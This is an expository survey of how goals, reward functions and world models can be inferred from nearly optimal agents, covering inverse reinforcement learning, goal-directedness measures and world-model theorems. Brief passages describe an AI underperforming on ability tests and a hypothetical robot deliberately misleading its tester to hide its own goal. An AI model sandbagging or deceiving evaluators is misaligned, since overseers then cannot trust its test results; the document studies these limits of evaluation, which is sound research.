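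Predicting what the shopper will buy next is harder than ranking past purchases, because the next choice may also fall short of the best one by up to ε. If the price of a single good rises by d, purchases can increase by at most 2ε/d, which follows from adding the inequalities for the two choices. When ε is $2, the shopper could buy at most four more units after a price rise of $1, but up to 40 more after a rise of 10 cents. To make such predictions, Allen and Rehbeck assume that the shopper's errors at new prices will be no larger than those needed to explain the existing data. They acknowledge that this assumption is questionable when the new situation is very different.

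They apply the method to gasoline purchases in a 2001 survey of American households. They first smooth the data to estimate how much a representative household would buy at each price. At some prices, the estimated demand rises with the price, which contradicts the exact model, so it can't make any predictions. But a small ε is enough to fit the data, and the resulting bounds on utility and on the welfare effects of price changes are fairly narrow. The bounds on quantities depend much more on how they smooth the data. The square-root rule would lead one to expect this, since a small loss limits differences in utility much more tightly than differences in quantity.

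### Choices between separate options

The square-root rule requires options arbitrarily close to the best one. When there are only a few options, the best may be better than every other by more than ε, and then an ε-optimal agent that doesn't choose at random must take it. Suppose three holidays are worth 1, 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.2 has to choose the first, just as an exact maximiser would. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.3 could also choose the second.

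An agent that randomizes its choices can sometimes take a worse option if the tolerance applies to its average loss. With a gap of 0.3 between the best two options and a tolerance of 0.03, it can pick the second-best option up to 10% of the time. If the tolerance is less than half the gap, the agent still picks the best option most often, so an observer who sees many choices can identify it.

Separate options can even help an observer get around the square-root rule. Suppose the thermostat has only two settings, 15 and 25. For someone whose ideal is 20.1, the discomfort is worth 26.01 cents an hour at 15 and 24.01 cents at 25. The 2-cent difference exceeds the 1-cent tolerance, so the person must choose 25. In general, choosing 25 shows that the ideal is at least 19.95, and choosing 15 shows that it is at most 20.05. An observer can repeat the test with other pairs of settings 10 degrees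 apart and find the ideal to within about 0.05 degrees. The same tolerance left an uncertainty of a full degree when the person could choose any setting. The improvement depends on discomfort being equally bad on both sides of the ideal, even 5 degrees away, and on the person tolerating no more than 1 cent when larger amounts are at stake.

In Chetty's data, people had much more to gain from responding to a tax change by taking a job than by adjusting their hours. Between 1993 and 1996, the United States expanded a tax credit for people with low earnings. A parent of two who could earn $5,000, and who had been indifferent between working and not working, stood to gain about $1,000 a year by taking a job. Someone already earning $5,000 received the larger credit without doing anything, and would have gained only about $50 more by adjusting their hours. Most studies found that the expansion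 led more people to work but hardly changed the hours of those already working.

Economists had generally concluded that taxes have a much larger effect on whether people work than on how long they work. Chetty argues that frictions, rather than preferences, may explain the difference. The possible error in demand is proportional to δ for a yes-or-no choice, but to the square root of δ for a quantity that people can vary freely. With an elasticity of 1 and a δ of 1%, the share of people who buy a good can be about 1% away from the optimum, compared with 14% for a freely variable quantity. With the same δ, an observed elasticity of 0.2 after a 20% price change implies a structural elasticity between 0.18 and 0.22 for a yes-or-no choice, compared with 0.02 to 2.38 for a freely variable quantity.

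The error is small because only people who are close to indifferent can make the wrong choice and lose little by it. If many people are close to indifferent, a small price change may reveal almost nothing. With a δ of 1%, a price change of less than 2% sets no upper limit on the elasticity, since a large group could gain from switching, but by less than the cost of switching. An observer who doesn't know the gaps between an agent's options has the same difficulty with a single choice. Choosing A over B shows only that B is at most ε better than A, and the agent may well prefer B.

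## Inferring a reward function from a nearly optimal policy

An agent that acts over many steps has to consider what each action makes possible later. Machine learning researchers describe its behaviour with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the value of a policy is the expected total of these rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a policy with a high value under a given reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy is given and the problem is to find a reward function that explains it.

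### What perfectly optimal behaviour leaves open

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Constant reward functions are always among them, just as a constant utility function fits any list of purchases. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a margin. This excludes constant functions, but the agent's actual reward function may not have a large margin.

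Suppose someone can go from home straight to the office, for a reward of 1, or stop at a café on the way. Arriving at the café has a reward of 0, and going on to the office has a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so they stop at the café. If arriving at the café instead had a reward of 90 and going on had a reward of −98, the café route would still be worth 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8. We therefore can't tell from the person's route whether they love arriving at the café and hate leaving it.

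This change is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ is 100 at the café and 0 elsewhere. We can also multiply all rewards by the same positive number, or redistribute reward among an action's possible results without changing the average. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) recall a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

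Confusing two such reward functions does no harm as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But an optimal policy doesn't reveal the whole ranking. The person who stops at the café might value the direct route at 1.7 or at −1,000.

### Epsilon as a share of the gap

Allowing the agent to be slightly worse than optimal adds another ambiguity. As with utility functions, the size of a loss is meaningful only after we fix the scale. So for any positive epsilon, we can scale down any reward function until any given policy is within epsilon of optimal.

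To prevent this, we can define epsilon as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst attainable values. Suppose an agent takes option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time. If A is better by d, the agent loses 0.1d on average, and if B is better by d, it loses 0.9d.

| Epsilon | Without normalisation | With the gap fixed at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | A better by up to 0.9, or B by up to 0.1 | nothing fits |
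| 0.5 | A better by up to 5, or B by up to 0.56 | A is better |
| 0.9 | A better by up to 9, or B by up to 1 | either could be better |

With the gap fixed at 1, any epsilon from 0.1 to just below 0.9 singles out A. Fixing the gap at 1 assumes that the agent cares which option it gets, because an indifferent agent has a gap of zero.

With more than two options, normalisation doesn't determine which is best. If we add an option C that the agent never takes and set epsilon to 0.2, C could be the best option, with a value of 1, provided B is worth 0 and A is worth at least 0.89. Whatever the ranking, A must be worth at least 0.78. As with the thermostat in the previous section, we can infer more from a small loss about how bad the usual choice can be than about which choice is best.

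*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same normalisation to judge whether an agent intends to bring about an event. If the event's probability ranges from 0.2 under the worst policy to 0.8 under the best, an agent that brings it about with probability 0.65 has an "intention quotient" of 0.75. When the two extremes are close together, the thesis treats the quotient as weak evidence of intent, since the agent's actions hardly affect whether the event happens.

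*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers dividing the agent's value by the best value instead of subtracting one from the other, and finds that this also has scaling problems. Multiplying both values by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, but adding the same large constant to both brings it close to 1.

### Learning from several imperfect agents

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define the feasible reward set as all reward functions under which the agent's loss lies within given limits. They show that no algorithm can estimate this set efficiently in environments with very many states, even under some simplifying assumptions. They therefore score each proposed reward function by the agent's loss under it, which an algorithm can often estimate efficiently.

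Watching more agents with the same reward function shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that observing imperfect agents alongside an optimal one can shrink this set a lot. Sometimes imperfect agents are enough on their own.

For example, suppose three agents each face the same three choices between A and B. Each agent picks B once, in a different choice, and A otherwise. We know that each loses at most a third of the gap, which we fix at 1. Let n be B's total advantage across any choices where B is better, so that A's total advantage across the other choices is 1 − n. One agent loses A's advantage in each choice where A is better, and two agents lose B's advantage in each choice where B is better. The three losses therefore add up to (1 − n) + 2n = 1 + n. This sum can't exceed 1, so n is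 zero. Each agent's loss is then A's advantage in the choice where that agent picked B, so A must be better by exactly 1/3 in every choice. If we know only that each agent loses at most 0.4, A is still better in every choice, by between 0.2 and 0.4.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give two general conditions for this kind of inference. It works if some average of the agents' behaviour is close to optimal and their permitted losses are small. It also works if, for every badly wrong reward function, at least one agent would exceed its permitted loss.

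Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each simulated agent knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. To score an inferred reward function, they measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best value possible under that function. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one agent and 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes noisily optimal behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever agents do often, and most of these agents ignored any given portal.

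In another test, a small language model was trained on arithmetic problems using five simulated demonstrators, each of whom handled only one of five tools correctly. The model scored the best answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, and a constant reward would have got 50%.

The method needs an upper limit on each agent's loss, and a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function. Kim and colleagues normalise rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, but this still allows a constant reward function. To avoid choosing a constant function, they pick the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

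### Mistakes or unusual goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer about an agent's reward function if we put no limit on how badly the agent behaves. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess might want to win but play badly, or might be losing on purpose.

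Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't settle which reward function it has, although it can remove much of the ambiguity when we know that the agent is optimal.

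One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

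- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy anyway.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in every state, and succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does in every state, and always fails.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and add a step to the planner that reverses it back, the policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer.

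The explanation we would consider correct is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, and their evidence is that people's judgements of rationality vary. In 1974, for example, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The theorems about simplicity also assume a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign are short.

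The potential harm is large. A policy that loses some share of the gap under one reward function loses the rest under the opposite one. So any policy we choose on the agent's behalf loses at least half of the gap under one of the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some. A limit on the agent's loss is one such assumption. If the agent loses less than half of the gap, a reward function and its opposite can't both fit. The limit also rules out the agent that always fails, and fixing the gap at 1 rules out the agent that wants nothing. However, no limit, however strict, rules out the agent that wants to do exactly what it does, since that agent loses nothing. To exclude it, we have to restrict the reward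 function, for example by making it depend only on the results of actions.

Other assumptions concern the planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, lists attempts to add detail to models of behaviour by hand and attempts to learn such models from data. One project that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

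### Small errors in the assumed model

If the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be very wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

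A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent chooses better options more often. If one of two options is better by d, the agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a higher β means less noise. With β = 1, an agent that prefers A by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and an agent that prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the estimated choice frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

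Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model has this problem, however small the error in the policy. Fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't help, because a large constant can account for nearly all of that size. Fixing the gap at 1 does help in the example, since the agent would then choose its favourite 73% of the time, but we also have to know β, which determines how noisy the agent is. If we observe the policy exactly, a wrong β is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

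A wrong discount factor is more serious. In the café example, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 might infer rewards of 90 for arriving at the café and −98 for going on. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.91, these rewards make the café route worth 90 − 0.91 × 98 = 0.82, less than the 1 for going straight to the office. An agent maximizing the inferred rewards would take the wrong route. Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake about the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5 or more in almost any environment.

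The same is true of mistakes about the outcomes of actions. Suppose a button turns on a red or a blue light, and the observer thinks the chance of red is 0.6. Rewards of 80 for red and −120 for blue then average zero, so the observer can't distinguish them from no reward. If the actual chance is 0.5, the rewards average −20. The observer may also have to infer the agent's beliefs about such chances, a problem that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies.

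These worst cases require large rewards that almost cancel. If we know that every reward in the café example is between −2 and 2, shaping combined with an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of the café route by at most about 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this way, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true one. Observing the agent in several environments can also help. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if actions have sufficiently different effects across these environments, the inferred rewards can transfer to new environments even if the rewards are not fully identified.

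### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Inverse reinforcement learning always returns some reward function, even for an agent that behaves at random. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much a proposed goal helps us predict what an agent does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour.

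Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a utility function and considers every level of competence at maximising it. For each level, it finds the most random policy with that expected utility. In a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies for different values of β. The measure then takes the policy that best predicts the agent's actions and compares its accuracy with that of guessing at random:

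average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions).

For a series of decisions, we add up these differences.

In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log probability of its moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The agent that takes option A 90% of the time scores 0.37 for a utility function that favours A.

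Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. The constant can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A constant utility function scores zero, because it predicts only random behaviour. By contrast, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that if an agent is anything that responds optimally to some utility function, then every variable is an agent, because any response is optimal under a constant utility function.

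A policy can be exactly optimal and still score low. Suppose nine of ten options are equally good and the tenth is worse. An agent that always takes the same good option scores log(10/9), or about 0.11, because choosing at random would usually do just as well. Under a utility function that values only the option it takes, the same agent scores log 10, or about 2.30.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the actual reward function fell. But the highest score they found for any utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal than the real one explained that behaviour better.

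The search must not allow utility functions that depend directly on the agent's actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as every policy fits an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The score can also be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable the agent cares about.

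The measure also does not reliably distinguish goals from the means to them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires trying out other policies in the environment, which may be impractical when the environment is complex.

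Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese. This is a weak objection because the measure gives all those policies a score of zero. Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all of these goals equally well. Moving the mouse to other mazes could distinguish some of these goals, but only the ones we have thought of. They also argue that the calculation quickly becomes intractable with two mice that each respond to the other. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

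### Separating effort from ability

A policy can be suboptimal because the agent isn't trying or because it can't do better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these causes by first testing a model's abilities. In one task, the model has to build a tower of a given height from blocks, which requires measuring the blocks accurately. The paper estimates how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities, then places its actual performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is full use. If random choices succeed 10% of the time, full use of the model's abilities would succeed 60% of the time, and the model actually succeeds 35% of the time, it scores 0.5.

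This is near-optimality again, but normalised so that the best value is the best this agent could achieve. A clumsy agent that does its best therefore gets a full score. Testing abilities separately provides some of the information about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't get from the policy alone. However, this relies on the model trying its best on the tests. If it doesn't, we will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A score above 1 would reveal the error, but a smaller error could go unnoticed.

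*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task is weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore examines the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also expect that understanding a network's internal workings could help show which variables its goals involve. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that internal evidence, like behaviour, leaves it unclear how finely to describe a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists defining goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them in AI systems as a task for mathematicians.

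## Inferring a world model from an agent with bounded regret

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a description of its environment. If we already know the goal, we can instead use the behaviour to learn about the environment. For example, if a commuter who is never late takes the motorway every day except Friday, the motorway is probably slow on Fridays.

Several recent theorems show that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on enough different tasks, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices. These theorems assume the agent is nearly optimal, whereas Savage's theorem assumes only consistent preferences, and the beliefs it derives may be completely wrong about the world.

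### Low regret after many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, and that the decision doesn't change the facts that determine how good it is. A prescription for painkillers meets the last condition if it doesn't affect which diseases the patient has.

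Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent how. The change might fix a variable at some value or shift it, either for certain or with some probability. The agent's regret must be at most δ after every such change to any combination of variables.

Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that a doctor's patients may have disease X, disease Y or both, and the doctor can't test for either. A painkiller has a net benefit of 0.6 for patients with Y and a net harm of 0.4 for everyone else, so it is worth giving if the probability of Y is above 0.4. The hospital cures all the patients of X, which leaves each with an unknown probability p of having Y. It then cures Y in a random selection of patients. If a fraction q of the patients don't get this second cure, the probability of Y is qp. If a doctor with no regret starts giving the painkiller when q reaches 0.5, then 0.5p = 0.4, so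 p is 0.8.

We can repeat the test for a hospital where everyone has X. If the doctor now switches at a q of 0.44, the probability of Y is 0.9. X therefore makes Y more likely, and we learned this without observing either disease.

If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.04, either decision is acceptable whenever qp is within 0.04 of 0.4. The switch at 0.5 then shows only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88, and the switch at 0.44 gives a range of 0.81 to 0.99. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell whether X affects Y. With a maximum regret of 0.01, the ranges are 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.88 to 0.92, which don't overlap, so we can tell that X affects Y.

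Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If the agent has no regret, its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that influences its utility. This model specifies the probabilities and which variables directly affect others. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the agent's utility but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, the error in each probability is at most proportional to δ, and the reconstructed model may omit weak causal links but never includes false ones. No single stability constant works for all environments, because the error can be large for a variable that hardly affects which decision is best.

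They also prove that, conversely, a causal model whose probabilities are off by a small ε is enough to find decisions with regret proportional to ε.

The method was tested on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. It identified the direction of the effect about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options.

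The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under many different changes to its environment. The doctor, for example, has to decide well even in a hospital where everyone has just caught X. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who has seen the agent in only one environment may be unable to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows this for an AI system that maximises expected utility according to its own causal model. The model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment, but several causal models could do so.

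In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The table gives percentages of all patients.

| | Good blood pressure | Poor blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 40% | 60% |
| Recover with A | 20% | 20% |
| Recover with B | 40% | 20% |

The AI chooses B because 60% of patients recover with B and only 40% with A. It then moves to a hospital where every patient takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data don't show how the 60% with poor blood pressure would respond to treatment after taking the drug, because they may differ from the other patients in other ways that affect recovery. The recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with B, and from 20% to 80% with A. Depending on its causal model, the AI might believe that B is better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40, so we can't predict which treatment it will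 choose.

We can predict the AI's choice if most patients already had good blood pressure. Suppose 90% did, and that 80% of all patients both had good blood pressure and recovered with B, compared with 40% with A. The other 10% of patients can add at most 10 points to either recovery rate, so B's rate must be at least 30 points higher than A's. If the AI is only nearly optimal and ignores differences of up to λ, we can predict its choice only if λ is less than 30 points.

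Errors in the AI's model make prediction harder. If its probabilities for the original hospital can be off by up to 0.1, B could be about 55 points worse in the first example, instead of 40. If we tell the AI that its patients' blood pressure will change but not how, no data from the original hospital can rule out either treatment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible models.

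### Choices that reveal probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage, such as a robot breaking beyond repair.

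A tester gives the agent goals, each of which is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

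Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7, after which the door closes again. To find this probability, the tester gives the robot a choice between two ways to succeed:

- turn left, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times
- turn right, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should turn towards the more likely result. The probability of at most six openings is 0.35, so when k is 6 it should turn right. The probability of at most seven is 0.62, so when k is 7 it should turn left. The tester raises k from zero until the robot first turns left, then divides that k by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for an optimal robot.

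A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other. With 10 presses, it could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. With 100 presses, it has to switch between 68 and 72. More presses make the test more precise because the proportion of openings becomes more predictable.

Each press adds two subgoals to the sequence, one for pressing the button and one for the result. The first turn adds another, so N presses have a depth of 2N + 1. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

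√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the maximum depth at which the failure rate holds. The table gives this bound for P = 0.5, where it is largest.

| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | no guarantee |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

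An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent still reveals a lot about its environment if it does so for very deep goals. The error bound is also loose. For the robot with 100 presses and a failure rate of 0.5, the bound is 0.065, but the true error is at most about 0.02. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly like δ/√n + 1/n.

The agent may know little about rare events. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is 0.006, so the agent could behave as if the event were impossible.

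This model is also less detailed than the causal model in the earlier theorem. Suppose an alarm and a light always come on together. A robot can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which one triggers the other, but it would need to know this if someone disconnected one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

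### Why one-step goals reveal so little

An agent that can achieve only immediate goals doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. If the goal is to have the door open after one step, the robot only has to know which of its buttons is most likely to open it. It would press the same button whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfectly optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any single probability. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so no choice can rule out any value. Deeper goals avoid this problem by letting the tester compare the button with a threshold instead of with another button. The threshold plays the same role as the wheel of fortune used to measure matching probabilities.

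### Experiments on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
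| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more training, which had low average failure rates.

However, these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model learns one anyway. The remaining errors probably come from the agents' models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries produces an average error of about 0.03.

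Richens and colleagues point out that the procedure can also recover mistaken beliefs. If an agent nearly maximises its chance of success according to its own model, then by the same proof its choices reveal that model, with the same error bound. This result is closer to Savage's theorem but requires less information, because the observer needs to see only what the agent chooses, not how it ranks all the alternatives.

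### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The limit is necessary for this kind of test because a robot that turns left or right by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, so its failure rate is never above one half even though it knows nothing about the button.

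The error bound is larger for agents that randomise. For a probability of 0.5 and 50 presses, the bound at a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. At a failure rate of 0.49 the bound rises to 0.27, but it still shrinks towards zero as the number of presses grows.

Cifuentes also shows that the tester can use much simpler goals. The goal with ten presses allows any of the 1,024 possible sequences of results, each paired with the appropriate first turn, but Cifuentes needs only goals that allow two sequences. The error shrinks like log n/n, faster than 1/√n.

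The simplified procedure in the experiments also offers two sequences. For example, the robot can aim for ten openings in a row or for k failures in a row. Ten openings have a probability of 0.028, which is lower than the probability of two failures (0.09) but slightly higher than the probability of three (0.027). An optimal robot therefore aims for failures when k is 2 and switches to openings when k is 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.72.

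The disadvantage is that even the best possible agent almost never achieves such goals. The probability of 100 openings in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so nobody could check the robot's failure rate by watching it try. By contrast, the better of the two options in the original test succeeds at least half the time.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, but it may be impossible to recover the probabilities when different states look the same. If two rooms look and behave exactly alike, a robot can achieve any goal about what it sees without knowing how often it moves between them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also studies hidden states, but limits the agent's average regret instead of its worst-case regret. A single bet on what the agent will observe shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below some threshold, but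 repeating the bet with several thresholds reveals its predictions.

### Is the model inside the agent?

Some researchers take these results as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, and cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents need a world model. The theorem does show that the agent's policy must contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a separate component for making predictions.

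A robot could look up every move in an enormous table, with an entry for each goal and each history. In the entries for the test with ten presses, the first move changes from right to left when k reaches 7. A tester could recover the probability of 0.7 from the table, although the robot doesn't store this number or use it to plan. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains. Filling in the table correctly would still require information about the button, so any method of training must involve learning about the environment.

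Whether the table counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations represented the board position, and when the researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the current state, but not that it has a model of how actions change the state. Looking inside an agent can also reveal knowledge that the behavioural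 test misses, for example when the agent has an accurate model but plans badly.

### The tester chooses the goals

All these theorems take the agent's goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, and in the later work the tester tells the agent what to achieve. The reward ambiguity described in the previous section therefore doesn't arise, but the theorems also can't be used to infer any goals the agent has of its own. A satellite navigation system that finds a nearly optimal route to any address must contain an accurate road map, but it has no destination until a driver enters one.

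An agent's own goals could invalidate the test. Suppose the robot wants the door to stay closed, so it always turns left to suggest that the button doesn't work. The tester would estimate the probability of the door opening as zero, and couldn't tell from the robot's choices alone whether it was misleading them or was obedient and had a broken button. The assumption of a low failure rate rules out this case, but only because that assumption requires the robot to pursue whatever goal it is given.

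An accurate model doesn't narrow down the agent's goals either. By Richens and Everitt's converse, an agent can use the same causal model to make good decisions under any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. Two robots could therefore give identical answers to every test, even if, without instructions, one stays still and the other collects batteries.

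## The dispute over whether avoiding waste implies pursuing goals

An accurate world model doesn't show what an agent wants, or whether it wants anything at all. A well-known argument in AI safety approaches that question through waste. It uses theorems about sure loss and dominance to conclude that very capable AI systems will have goals:

1. If an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility for any utility function, the agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
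2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility for some utility function.
4. Anything that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
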